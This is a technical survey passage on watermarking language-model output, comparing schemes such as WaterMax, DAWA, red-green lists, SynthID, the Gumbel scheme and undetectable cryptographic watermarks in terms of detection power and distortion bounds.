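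*WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) also selects among texts written by the original model. Its simplest version generates n texts and returns the one with the lowest p-value. The detector misses only if all n p-values are above α, so the detection power is 1 − (1 − α)^n. To detect 95% of texts at α = 1%, n must be at least 299.

This version distorts the output slightly more than necessary because it keeps searching for a lower p-value after finding a text that the detector would flag. The lowest of n p-values has density n(1 − u)^(n − 1) at u, which gives a per-key divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 4.70 nats for n = 299. In the survey experiment, choosing the best of several rows also caused more distortion than the minimum.

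Generating hundreds of complete texts for each reply is impractical, so WaterMax itself works in chunks. It writes several drafts of the first chunk, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats the process for each later chunk, continuing from the text it has kept. With nine chunks and 15 drafts of each, it generates as many tokens as 15 complete texts. Giboulot and Furon's formula gives a detection rate of 96% at α = 10⁻⁶ for this setup if the detector knows where the chunks begin. The next table lists the divergences for both versions of WaterMax, which follow from the density above.

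| Method | α and β | Per-key divergence (nats) | Complete texts generated per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampler | 1%, 5% | 4.18 | 95 on average |
| Best of n texts | 1%, 5% | 4.70 | 299 |
| Rejection sampler | 10⁻⁶, 4% | 13.1 | 960,000 on average |
| Best of n texts | 10⁻⁶, 4% | 14.0 | 3.2 million |
| WaterMax in chunks | 10⁻⁶, 4% | 16.0 | 15 |

Accepting three nats more than the minimum therefore reduces the computation by a factor of 64,000.

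The figures for WaterMax assume that the drafts differ enough to have independent p-values. But a model asked "Who are you?" will begin most of its drafts with "I am", so WaterMax uses beam search to give each draft of a chunk a different opening of a few tokens. Giboulot and Furon tested WaterMax with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three creative writing tasks, producing 296 texts of at most 256 tokens, with 16 chunks per text and ten drafts per chunk. At α = 10⁻⁶, the detector caught almost every text whatever the temperature, and perplexity rose by virtually nothing with six-token openings. A red-green list with δ = 3 raised perplexity significantly more and was still much harder to detect.

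If the drafts were independent, this version of WaterMax had a per-key divergence of about 22 nats. This divergence doesn't show up in perplexity because, averaged over keys, choosing among different drafts by pseudorandom scores is the same as choosing one at random.

### The minimum averaged over keys

The second theorem starts from a single text x. A person might write x without the model, so the detector may flag it under at most a share α of all keys. The probability, over keys, that the model writes x and the detector flags it therefore can't exceed α. Nor can it exceed q̄(x), the probability that the model writes x at all. Adding up the smaller of these two limits over all texts gives the highest possible detection power, so the miss rate satisfies

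β ≥ Σ (q̄(x) − α)₊.

Here (y)₊ means y if y is positive and zero otherwise, so the sum adds up the amounts by which texts exceed the probability α. A provider that tolerates an averaged distortion of ε can choose any q̄ within ε of p. The least possible miss rate is the smallest value that the sum takes over these choices. For total variation distance, Haiyun He and colleagues give a formula:

least β = (Σ(p(x) − α)₊ − min(ε, Σ(α − p(x))₊))₊.

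The first sum is the excess probability above α. The second is the room below α, into which the sampler can move that excess.

Suppose one reply to a prompt has probability 0.3, and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.7 equally. At α = 1%, the first reply exceeds the limit of 0.01 by 0.29. Each of the others has probability 0.0007, well below the limit.

| Averaged distortion allowed, ε | Least miss rate | Probability of the favourite reply |
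|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0.01 |

To make every reply detectable, the model can almost never give its most likely reply. That would greatly reduce quality if that reply was the correct answer to a question.

When a model has very few possible replies, even unlimited distortion doesn't help. If it can answer only "yes", with probability 0.7, or "no", with probability 0.3, the excess at α = 1% is 0.98, and no reply has a probability below α that a watermark could raise. The detector will therefore miss at least 98% of these answers under any watermark.

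The limit becomes stricter if the watermark must carry a message, such as a user's identifier. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (Haiyun He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for m possible messages the same formula holds with α/m in place of α. The proof assumes that nobody can learn the message from the text alone or from the secret random numbers alone. With 100 messages, the limit in the example drops from 1% to 0.01%, which is below the probability of every reply. The detector then misses the watermark or reads the wrong message at least 90% of the time, whatever the distortion.

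### Why the two theorems are compatible

When no text has a probability above α, the second theorem allows a watermark with no misses and no distortion when averaged over keys. The first theorem still requires a per-key divergence of at least ln(1/α), or 4.6 nats at α = 1%. The earlier example of a hundred equally likely replies meets both limits exactly.

More generally, the rejection sampler can reach the per-key minimum with zero averaged distortion if the key chooses the flagged set S suitably. S must have probability α under p for every key, and every text must belong to S under a share α of the keys. The average of q_k(x) over keys is then

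p(x)·(α·(1 − β)/α + (1 − α)·β/(1 − α)) = p(x).

The sampler makes each text much more likely under a few keys and less likely under the rest, and these changes cancel.

They can't cancel this way for the favourite reply, which has probability 0.3. Any set S that contains it has probability at least 0.3 under p, so a detector limited to α = 1% under each key can never flag it. A key could select 14 of the rare replies, with a total probability of 0.98%, and the sampler could return only those. The detector would miss no watermarked replies, and the per-key divergence would be 4.63 nats, close to the minimum. But the model would never give its favourite reply, and the averaged total variation distance would be 0.3. A scheme can therefore be almost optimal by the first theorem but do badly by the second.

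Hengzhi He and colleagues criticise the other group's framework for treating the secret numbers as truly random. They say that computing these numbers from the key with a pseudorandom function, as real systems do, adds a loss of fidelity that the theory leaves out. That loss is the difference between per-key and averaged distortion. Whether it matters depends on how often users encounter the same scores again.

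### How much entropy a distortion-free watermark needs

The first theorem also gives a minimum entropy for schemes that preserve the distribution of a single text when averaged over keys. For these schemes, the mean of KL(q_k‖p) equals the mutual information between the text and the key, which can't exceed the entropy of the text. The text must therefore have at least 4.18 nats of entropy for α = 1% and β = 5%. That takes about 42 tokens at 0.1 nats per token and about 418 at 0.01.

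This improves on the minimum length that Lattimore proved. When both error rates are 1%, Lattimore's theorem requires 3.2 nats and the new bound requires 4.5, so the minimum length rises by 40%.

Enough entropy does not guarantee detection, though. The prompt with one favourite reply and 1,000 rare ones has 5.4 nats of entropy, more than the 4.18 required. But by the second theorem, any watermark with no averaged distortion misses at least 29% of the replies, because the detector can hardly ever flag the favourite. Most of the entropy comes from the rare replies, so it doesn't help detect the favourite.

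### Which texts the false positive rate covers

In the first theorem, α is the probability of flagging a text that the original model wrote without the watermark. A low α does not by itself protect people from being falsely flagged, because they don't write like the model. If legal contracts made up 1% of the model's output, a detector that flagged every contract and nothing else would have an α of 1%, but it would also flag every contract written by a lawyer.

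The second theorem has a stricter requirement, that the share of keys under which the detector flags a text must be at most α for every possible text, no matter who wrote it or how unusual it is. However, this is still an average over keys. Under the one key that a provider actually uses, the detector may flag particular human texts every time.

In the example with the favourite reply, this stronger guarantee raises the miss rate only slightly. If the false positive rate only had to be 1% on average over the original model's own texts, the detector could flag the favourite under about 3.2% of keys, because it needs to flag each rare reply under only 0.07% of keys. The lowest possible miss rate without averaged distortion would then fall from 29% to about 27%.

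### What the detector has to know

Haiyun He and colleagues show that whether a scheme can reach a lower bound depends on the shared randomness, meaning the random values available to both the sampler and the detector. In practice, these values come from the key.

In an example from their paper, a model gives the replies a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The shared randomness is a number u between 0 and 1. The sampler gives each reply its own section of this range, no longer than α, and leaves the rest as a final section:

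| Value of u | Sampler returns | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | a | a |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | b | b |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | c | c |
| 2/3 to 1 | a or b, in the ratio 3 to 1 | nothing |

Each reply keeps its original probability. A person who writes a or b has a 1/4 chance of being falsely accused. The last section holds the excess probability of a and b, which the detector couldn't flag without falsely accusing too many people. The detector therefore misses the replies from that section, which make up 1/3 of the total, the minimum possible.

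This construction always works for a continuous u, but the detector needs the model's probabilities to find the sections. If the shared randomness takes only a few values, the minimum may be unachievable. In the example, a single fair coin flip can't achieve it, because b would need its own set of values with a total probability between 1/4 and 1/3. Even with more suitable values, achieving the minimum may require the detector to make some decisions at random.

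One can also design the shared randomness for the model. In the example, it would take the values "a", "b", "c" and "none" with probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/3. The sampler returns the reply named, or chooses between a and b as before if the value is "none". The detector then only checks whether the text matches the value, so it doesn't need to know the model. The lowest possible miss rate is still 1/3. Haiyun He and colleagues prove that designing the randomness makes the detector simpler but never lowers the minimum miss rate below that for a continuous u.

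But the detector still has to obtain the value. Computing it from the key also requires the probabilities of "a", "b", "c" and "none", which depend on the model. The provider could instead store the value for each reply, but then detection would require a record of every reply as well as the key.

If both the randomness and the detector are fixed in advance, the miss rate can be much higher. Suppose the shared value is equally likely to be any of 100 names, only three of which refer to possible replies, and the detector again checks for a match. The detector then misses 97% of the replies. Its false positive rate is 1%, and the scheme has no way to use the rest of the 25% allowed. With exactly four equally likely values, the miss rate would return to 1/3. A 200-token text is one of about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible token sequences, so a sequence chosen uniformly would almost never be one the model was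 likely to write.

### Whole texts, single tokens and editing

Both theorems treat a text as a single choice among all possible texts. They also apply to samplers that choose one token at a time, since these produce a distribution over whole texts too. But such a sampler may be unable to reach the minimum distortion, because it has to fix the first words before generating the rest. Haiyun He and colleagues defend measuring distortion on whole sequences because quality is a property of the whole sequence, and limiting the distortion of each token would rule out useful schemes. That is a good reason to define distortion this way, but their 2026 papers leave open how closely a token-by-token sampler can approach the minimum.

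Neither theorem accounts for editing. A detector that flags only the one text specified by the shared randomness fails as soon as someone changes a word. Hengzhi He and colleagues leave robustness to the detector's designer, and their theorem gives the least distortion for any given detector. If the detector must also recognise edited texts, the bounds still hold, but the minimum distortion may be higher.

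WaterMax has a second detector for edited texts, which adds up the scores of all tokens and doesn't require the starting positions of the chunks. Giboulot and Furon derive a formula for its detection power after editing. For 16 chunks with ten drafts each, the formula gives a power of 99% at α = 10⁻⁶ for an unedited text and 59% if editing has destroyed a fifth of the scores. With a hash window of six tokens, changing one token in thirty could destroy that many.

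### DAWA, a practical version

Haiyun He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, turned the second theorem into an algorithm called DAWA. It applies the optimal construction to each token separately and limits the false positive rate for a single token to η, which was 0.2 in their experiments.

At each position, DAWA uses the key and the preceding tokens to draw a secret value, either a token or "none". The value is token x with probability min(p(x), η). If the value is a token, the sampler outputs it. Otherwise, the sampler uses fresh randomness to choose among the tokens with p(x) > η, in proportion to p(x) − η. The detector counts how many tokens match their secret values.

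With p = (0.7, 0.3), the value is each of the two tokens with probability 0.2 and "none" with probability 0.6. Averaged over keys, the output follows p, and 40% of the tokens match. In unwatermarked text, at most 20% are expected to match. A watermarked text of 200 such choices would therefore contain about 80 matches, compared with an expected 40 at most without the watermark. If one token is certain, it matches with probability 0.2 with or without the watermark, so it doesn't help detection. DAWA leaves part of the choice to fresh randomness, so its mean per-key divergence here is 0.34 nats per token, compared with 0.61 for the Gumbel scheme. That is still far above the 0.021 nats per token that the first theorem requires for a 200-token text.

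The detector needs the model's probabilities to recompute the secret values. DAWA estimates them without the prompt, using a smaller model with the same tokens, such as Llama2-7B for text from Llama2-13B. Haiyun He and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but detection still requires this smaller model. A poor estimate makes the detector miss more watermarked texts. It shouldn't increase false positives, because the secret value matches any particular token with probability at most η, whatever the smaller model predicts.

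The researchers compared DAWA with other watermarks on 200-token texts. They also masked half of the tokens in each watermarked text and had another model, T5-large, fill the gaps, which changed about 35% of the tokens. The table gives detection rates for Llama2-13B at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | News | News, edited | ELI5 answers | ELI5 answers, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list | 99.1% | 83.3% | 97.4% | 89.2% |
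| Gumbel scheme | 99.3% | 85.8% | 99.1% | 88.7% |
| DAWA | 99.8% | 86.0% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

DAWA's lead is small except on the edited ELI5 answers. The researchers also report a clear advantage at much lower false positive rates, down to 10⁻⁵, measured on 100,000 Wikipedia texts. The comparison at 10⁻⁵ is imprecise because the threshold there depends on a single false positive among the 100,000 texts.

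DAWA's quality results are harder to interpret. Its news texts had an average perplexity of 6.5, compared with 11.7 for the Gumbel scheme, 14.3 for the red-green list and 8.8 for human writing. The researchers take this as evidence that DAWA hardly affects quality. But DAWA and the Gumbel scheme are both supposed to preserve the model's distribution when averaged over keys, so they should have had almost the same perplexity. The comparison includes no unwatermarked text from the same model, so it can't show whether 6.5 is normal for that model or DAWA's text is unusually predictable.

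## The best trade-off within a family of watermarks

The bounds on distortion apply to every watermark, but the methods that reach them are often impractical. A provider usually chooses from a narrower family, such as watermarks that use red-green lists. A watermark is Pareto-optimal within a family if no other member has a higher detection rate at the same output quality, or better output quality at the same detection rate.

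Cai and colleagues tested red-green lists on Llama-3-8B at a false positive rate of one in a million. With a green share of γ = 0.7, raising the bias δ from 5 to 10 increased the per-key KL divergence on web text from 0.35 to 0.57 nats per token and lowered the detection rate from 97% to 93%, so the stronger bias is not Pareto-optimal. A list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 5 had a detection rate of 100% and a divergence of 0.65 nats. Both figures are higher than with γ = 0.7 and δ = 5, so the choice between these two settings depends on how much the provider values detection relative to low divergence.

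### Two optimal red-green rules

The best watermark also depends on how one measures the loss of quality. In *Optimizing watermarks for large language models*, Wouters (2023) considered every watermark that multiplies the probabilities of all green tokens by one factor and those of all red tokens by another. This family includes the usual constant bias and the hard red list. Wouters sought the most green tokens for a given increase in log-perplexity, computed with the original model.

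At any position, each unit of probability moved from red to green tokens changes log-perplexity by the same amount, which is the average of −ln p(x) over the green tokens minus its average over the red ones. With p = (0.7, 0.3), the change per unit is 0.85 nats if the second token is green and −0.85 if the first is. Since the change per unit doesn't rise as more probability moves, the way to move a given total with the least increase in log-perplexity is to move all the red probability at the positions where the change per unit is lowest, then at the next lowest, and so on. The optimal rule is therefore to always pick a green token where the change per unit is at most some limit β, and to sample normally elsewhere. For example, if "Obama" is red after "Barack", the change per unit is high, so the rule is to sample normally.

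Cai and colleagues instead minimised KL(q_k‖p) for a required average increase in green probability. They allowed a different bias for every token and position, but proved that the best solution uses one constant δ throughout a text. At a bias of δ, raising the green probability further increases the KL divergence at a rate of δ nats per unit. If two positions had different biases, lowering the larger and raising the smaller could therefore reduce the total divergence while keeping the expected number of green tokens the same.

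To compare the rules, suppose every choice is between two tokens with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.3), and one of them is green, with each equally likely to be the green token. Without a watermark, 50% of the chosen tokens are green.

| Rule | Green tokens | Change in log-perplexity | Per-key KL, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, β = 0 | 65% | −0.127 | 0.178 |
| Constant bias, δ = 0.73 | 65% | +0.018 | 0.054 |

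Each rule does better on the measure it was designed for and worse on the other. The all-or-nothing rule lowers perplexity because it raises the more likely token's share of positions to 85%.

Wouters tested the all-or-nothing rule by having OPT-350m write 64 continuations of 30 tokens for each of 500 news articles. With β at about 2, detection was high and the average log-perplexity was the same as without a watermark. A constant bias that detected equally well raised log-perplexity significantly. But the most surprising 1% of tokens were about equally improbable under both rules. At strong settings, detection power fell short of the predicted optimum. The prediction treats the colours of different tokens as independent, but some texts allow more green tokens than others.

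### A bias that adapts to the prompt

Cai and colleagues' optimal δ is constant within a text but differs between prompts, and the sampler can't know it before the text is finished. Their algorithm learns it during generation. After each token, it updates the bias by

δ_new = δ + η·(target − gain),

where the gain is the increase in total green probability at that position and η is a small step size. If the gain was below the target, the bias goes up.

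For a text of T tokens, the average KL divergence provably exceeds the optimum, and the average gain misses its target, by at most order 1/√T. The proof assumes that the green tokens' original probabilities at different positions are independent draws from one distribution. If they aren't, the bound has an extra term that grows with how much the distribution varies over the text.

The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of one in a million, followed by the per-key KL divergence in nats per token.

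| Watermark | Web text | Long answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias, γ = 0.5, δ = 1 | 9%, 0.05 | 11%, 0.05 |
| Fixed bias, γ = 0.7, δ = 5 | 97%, 0.35 | 96%, 0.35 |
| Fixed bias, γ = 0.5, δ = 5 | 100%, 0.65 | 100%, 0.65 |
| Adaptive bias, target 0.3 | 98%, 0.34 | 98%, 0.31 |
| Adaptive bias, target 0.4 | 100%, 0.57 | 99%, 0.59 |

The adaptive bias is only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed one. Its main advantage is that it doesn't have to be tuned for each model. A fixed bias with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 was nearly optimal on Llama-3-8B but clearly not on OPT-2.7B. The setting that was nearly optimal on OPT-2.7B, γ = 0.7 and δ = 5, was not nearly optimal on Llama-3-8B.

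The algorithm also makes detection more uniform across prompts, which is not always desirable. Where green and red tokens are equally likely, a target of 0.3 requires only δ = 1.4, with a distortion of 0.19 nats per token. If every choice is between tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the same target requires δ = 5, and about 30% of the tokens would be the unlikely ones. Cai and colleagues similarly note that asking for the capital of the UK leaves less room for a watermark than asking for a favourite colour, so a demanding target may distort the factual answer. A fixed moderate bias would leave most such answers correct but undetected, which is usually the smaller harm.

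### Setting the parameters for a detection rate

An increase in green tokens is itself only a proxy for detection. The same increase is easier to notice when nearly all tokens are green by chance, because the count then varies less. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, therefore work with detection power directly. They assume that green tokens have a total probability of about γ at every position, so the watermark raises the green rate from γ to

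γ′ = γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

For a text of T tokens, the detection power is then approximately

Φ((√T·(γ′ − γ) − z·√(γ(1 − γ))) / √(γ′(1 − γ′))).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the detection threshold in standard deviations, which is 1.645 for α = 5%. The full formula also has a constant for correlation between tokens, but it doesn't affect which parameters are best. The KL divergence per token comes from the earlier red-green formula, where γ and γ′ are the probabilities of a green token before and after the bias.

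With these two formulas, a provider can cap the KL divergence and search for the γ and δ with the highest power, or fix a detection rate and search for the γ and δ with the smallest divergence. The provider runs the search once, before generating any text.

For high detection rates, a very large green list works best. With 50 tokens and α = 5%, Wang and colleagues find that γ should be just below 0.95. To see why this is efficient, suppose the sampler bans a random 8% of the vocabulary at each position. All 50 watermarked tokens are then green, which would happen by chance with probability 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. If the green tokens always have 92% of the probability before the ban, the total divergence is 50 × (−ln 0.92) ≈ 4.2 nats, the minimum for any watermark with no misses at that false positive rate.

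Predictable text violates the assumption, however. When "Obama" is almost certain, the green tokens have nearly all of the probability or almost none. A sampler that banned 8% of the vocabulary would exclude "Obama" 8% of the time. Cai and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3-8B offer an independent check of the KL formula at γ = 0.5:

| Bias δ | Predicted KL, nats per token | Measured KL, nats per token |
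|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.2 |

The formula overestimates the distortion from a weak bias and underestimates the distortion from a very strong one. Wang and colleagues report a close fit on three small models, with R² of at least 0.98 for both green rates and divergence. But they fitted lines whose slope could vary, which tests whether predictions and measurements are proportional, not whether they are equal. They also tested δ only up to 2.

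Their method nevertheless reduced distortion in experiments with 50-token texts. They replaced 10% of each watermarked text with unwatermarked text and used a detector that could leave out one suspicious stretch. The next table shows the lowest KL divergence on web text, in nats per token, at which the detector still caught at least 95% of the texts at α = 5%.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Grid search | Cai and colleagues | Wouters |
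|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| OPT-125M | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The grid search covered green shares only up to 0.9, where banning all red tokens gives a KL divergence of about 0.105 nats. Its best results are close to that figure, so much of the improvement may come from allowing a larger green list. Wouters's rule is also at a disadvantage here because it minimises perplexity rather than KL divergence.

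Wang and colleagues checked whether KL divergence predicts how similar a watermarked text is to an unwatermarked one. Across their settings, it explained 87% of the variation in ROUGE, 79% in BERTScore and 57% in BLEU. This supports using KL divergence as a rough guide for comparing red-green settings, though similarity to the model's usual output is not the same as quality.

### One optimisation problem for several watermarks

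Gloaguen and colleagues extend this approach beyond red-green lists. They fix the distribution of the token scores and a detector that uses only the key and the text. Writing g_k(x) for the score of token x under key k, they look for the sampler that solves

maximise the mean over k of Σ q_k(x)·g_k(x), subject to D(q_k, q̄, p) ≤ ε for every k.

Without the limit, the sampler would always choose the token with the highest score, however low its probability under the model. The distortion measure D can depend on q_k, on q̄ or on both, and different choices lead to different watermarks.

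**A limit on per-key KL divergence gives the red-green list.** One can replace the limit with a penalty and maximise

Σ q_k(x)·g_k(x) − (1/δ)·KL(q_k‖p).

Let q*(x) be p(x)·e^(δg_k(x)) divided by Z, the sum of these products over all tokens. Expanding KL(q_k‖q*) shows that the expression above equals

(1/δ)·(ln Z − KL(q_k‖q*)).

Z doesn't depend on q_k, so the maximum is at q_k = q*, where the last divergence is zero. If green tokens score 1 and red tokens score 0, q* is the result of adding δ to every green logit. A fixed δ corresponds to a fixed penalty rather than a fixed limit ε, because the bias would have to change with p at every token to keep the divergence at exactly ε. If ε is large enough, the optimal sampler never picks a red token.

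**A limit on per-key chi-square distance gives a SynthID round.** This distance is Σ(q_k(x) − p(x))²/p(x). With a penalty of half the distance, setting the derivative for each token to zero gives

g_k(x) − (q_k(x) − p(x))/p(x) = c,

where c is the same for all tokens. Therefore q_k(x) = p(x)·(1 + g_k(x) − c), and c must equal the green mass G for the probabilities to sum to 1. That is the formula for one tournament round. Each later round solves the same problem with the previous round's output in place of p. Every step is therefore optimal by this measure, but the proof doesn't show that 30 rounds together are the best way to use a given total distortion.

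**A limit on averaged KL divergence gives the Gumbel scheme.** Suppose the scores g_k(x) are independent Gumbel numbers and q̄ must equal p. Since the chosen token x follows p on average, its mean score is the entropy H(p) plus the mean of g_k(x) + ln p(x). That sum can't exceed its maximum over all tokens, whose mean is about 0.577 for any p, so no sampler can achieve a mean score above 0.577 + H(p). The Gumbel scheme reaches this limit by always picking the token with the largest sum. The mean score in unwatermarked text is 0.577, so the scheme raises it by exactly H(p).

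If the limit on q̄ is above zero, the best sampler divides ln p(x) by 1 + δ before adding the score, where δ now sets the amount of distortion. Averaged over keys, this is the same as sampling at a higher temperature. The parameter δ gives the Gumbel scheme a strength setting, which it normally lacks.

Gloaguen and colleagues also derived two watermarks that limit the increase in log-perplexity. If the limit applies under every key, the sampler chooses at random between at most two tokens at each position. If it applies only on average over keys, the sampler picks the token with the largest g_k(x) + λ·ln p(x), with λ set to keep the average increase within the limit. With Gumbel scores and no increase allowed, λ is 1 and the result is again the Gumbel scheme. Other score distributions give other schemes.

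### What optimality meant in the experiments

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7. For each watermark and strength, the model wrote 200-token answers to 1,000 ELI5 questions, and the researchers recorded the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. The red-green list had the highest detection rate for a given per-key KL divergence, and a stronger version of the single SynthID round had the highest for a given chi-square distance. For a given average increase in log-perplexity, the scheme derived from that limit had the highest detection rate.

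The Gumbel scheme, however, was not the best for a given averaged KL divergence, although it is derived from a limit on that divergence. The theorem covers only samplers with the same score distribution, and the competing schemes used other scores and tests. The scheme with a per-key perplexity limit was also not the best when quality was measured by perplexity. The experiment averaged the increase in log-perplexity over many texts, which gives the same quantity as the limit averaged over keys, so meeting the stricter per-key limit could not give a sampler an advantage.

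Anyone who claims that a watermark is optimal therefore needs to state the family, distortion measure, score distribution and detector. If a scheme scores best on the measure used to derive it, that mostly confirms that the mathematics and the code are right. Testing whether the text is better requires a measure that the sampler didn't optimise.

The first of the two quality measures Gloaguen and colleagues used was perplexity under a different model, Qwen3-30B. When perplexity was the same as without a watermark, the scheme with the averaged perplexity limit detected best, followed by the Gumbel scheme and then SynthID. The results were similar on Ministral-3-14B, except that SynthID did much worse at high distortion. Qwen3-30B was independent of the sampler, but two language models often give high probability to the same words, so a scheme could still benefit from fitting the proxy.

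The second measure was accuracy on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The scheme with the averaged perplexity limit again had the best trade-off. Predictable wording alone doesn't make a program work or a calculation correct, so this is good evidence that the advantage is not merely an artefact of perplexity. However, the detection rates came from the ELI5 answers, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would recognise the programs and calculations, which usually carry less signal. It is also unclear which model was tested on the benchmarks, because it is Llama 3.1 8B in the text and Ministral-3-14B in the figure caption.

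Accuracy on one answer per question also doesn't measure diversity. The researchers therefore sampled 100 answers to each of 100 ELI5 questions and calculated self-BLEU, which rises as the answers share more short word sequences. They compared the schemes at settings that gave 95% detection. Schemes with lower perplexity tended to produce less varied answers. The Gumbel scheme and the scheme with the averaged perplexity limit had the lowest perplexity and the least diversity.

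Limits on q̄ alone allow deterministic sampling, and that theorem explains this result. A per-key limit instead forces the sampler to keep more of the original variety, so it has to create its signal by making some less likely words more common. However, the correlation was measured on only a handful of schemes.

### Couplings for predictable text

The Gumbel scheme has the highest expected score among distortion-free samplers that use Gumbel scores, but other scores might work better where the next token is fairly predictable. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for a single token. A coupling is a joint distribution of the token and the secret value that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. The sampler can therefore make the token and the secret value agree more often without distorting the token's distribution,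 averaged over secret values.

In the simplest version, the Correlated Channel, a random partition gives every token the label 0 or 1, and the key supplies a secret bit. The detector checks whether the chosen token's label matches the bit. Suppose there are two tokens, the first with probability 0.7 and label 0, the second with probability 0.3 and label 1. If the secret bit is 0, the sampler always picks the first token. If it is 1, the sampler picks the second with probability 0.6. Averaged over both bits, the first token still has probability 0.7, but the label matches the bit 80% of the time, compared with 50% without a watermark.

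If a fair coin decides whether the token is watermarked, a detector that relies on the match is right 65% of the time. With two labels, it cannot do better than 75%. When both tokens have the same label, there is no signal. Tsur and colleagues therefore look for the partition that works best against the least favourable distribution whose top probability is at most λ. For λ of at least 1/2, that distribution has only two possible tokens. The best partition divides the vocabulary into random halves, and for a large vocabulary the detector is right with probability (3 − λ)/4. This is 57.5% for λ = 0.7 but only 50.25% for λ = 0.99.

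In simulations with 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 20, the Correlated Channel was easier to detect than a red-green list at every bias tested when λ was 0.5. At λ = 0.8, a red-green list with a strong bias was easier to detect, but it changed the average distribution.

In a second 2025 paper, Tsur and colleagues present HeavyWater and SimplexWater, which optimise the scores as well as the coupling. They consider distributions whose most likely token has probability at most λ, with λ between 1/2 and 1, and assume independent secret values and a detector that averages the scores. At each token, the sampler solves an optimal transport problem, assigning the model's probability to the possible secret values so that the expected score is as high as possible without changing the average distribution. An optional adjustment then favours high-scoring tokens further but introduces some averaged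 distortion.

SimplexWater gives each token a score of 0 or 1 under each possible secret value, so a token's scores form a string of bits. Where two tokens have the same bit, the choice between them carries no signal, so the strings should differ in as many places as possible. For example, any two of the strings 011, 101 and 110 differ in two of their three places. Finding such strings is a classic problem in the theory of error-correcting codes, and SimplexWater uses a solution from that field.

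HeavyWater instead draws its scores from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extremely high values more often than a normal distribution does. In Tsur and colleagues' benchmarks, it had a better trade-off between detection and distortion than the Gumbel scheme, and SimplexWater did better than other watermarks with binary scores. But in Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme with an averaged perplexity limit, scores with heavier tails made the trade-off worse.

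A calculation for two tokens suggests how both can be true. The table gives the largest possible rise in the mean score, measured in standard deviations of an unwatermarked score, for a sampler that preserves p on average.

| Distribution of the scores | p = (0.5, 0.5) | p = (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| Normal | 0.56 | 0.038 |
| Gumbel | 0.54 | 0.044 |
| Lognormal (heavy-tailed) | 0.40 | 0.064 |

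The best distribution of scores depends on how predictable the text is. With p = (0.99, 0.01), the sampler can pick the rare token only 1% of the time, so it picks it only for the keys that give it an exceptionally high score. Heavy tails make those scores much higher. The number of tokens needed for detection is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the signal, so lognormal scores need about half as many tokens as Gumbel scores here. When the two tokens are equally likely, extreme values mostly add noise, and lognormal scores need almost twice as many tokens as Gumbel scores.

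## Watermarks that no efficient test can notice without the key

A watermark can be optimal by one measure of quality and poor by another, so the results so far depend on choosing the right one. Cryptographers avoid this choice by requiring that no efficient test can tell watermarked output from ordinary output without the key. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined this property, called undetectability, and built the first text watermark that provably has it.

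The definition imagines an observer with access to two models. The first is the original model. The second is either another copy of the original or the watermarked model under a random key. The observer can send any prompts to both, choosing each one in light of earlier replies, and then has to decide whether the second model is watermarked. The scheme is undetectable if, for every efficient observer,

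|P(answer "watermarked", given the watermarked model) − P(answer "watermarked", given the copy)|

is negligible. Both "efficient" and "negligible" depend on a security parameter λ, which also sets the length of the key. An efficient observer's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and a negligible gap shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every constant c.

Unlike distortion-freeness over many texts, undetectability therefore allows small differences, even in the distribution of a single reply.

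### From undetectability to quality

An undetectable watermark can't noticeably lower a model's score on any measure that an efficient program can compute, because comparing scores would reveal the watermark. This holds even for measures nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a watermark lowered a model's accuracy on a large supply of programming problems from 70% to 69%. An observer could give about 33,000 problems to the model with the watermark and as many to the model without it, run the resulting programs, and usually detect the watermark by comparing pass rates. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, consider this guarantee the main reason to want undetectability. They grant that a watermark could make noticeable changes that do no harm, but argue that nobody can check quality in every application of a general-purpose model.

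The argument also limits how much quality can vary from key to key. With the Gumbel scheme, accuracy on HumanEval varied between keys, though the average over keys barely changed. An undetectable scheme can't have such shifts under more than a negligible share of keys, because an observer who can compare the watermarked model with the original would notice a shift in either direction.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, add that developers build many features into a model, each of which may make it slightly worse. Undetectability guarantees that the watermark adds almost nothing to the total loss in quality.

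The conclusion covers only quality that an efficient test can measure. The theorem doesn't rule out a watermark that makes programs more likely to contain flaws that would take longer than the age of the universe to find. Golowich and Moitra consider this gap unimportant, because anything people do with a model's output is itself an efficient computation. This argument is persuasive for software, but for human readers it also assumes that an efficient program could in principle reproduce their judgements. The definition also covers only the text of the replies, so an undetectable watermark could still slow the model down.

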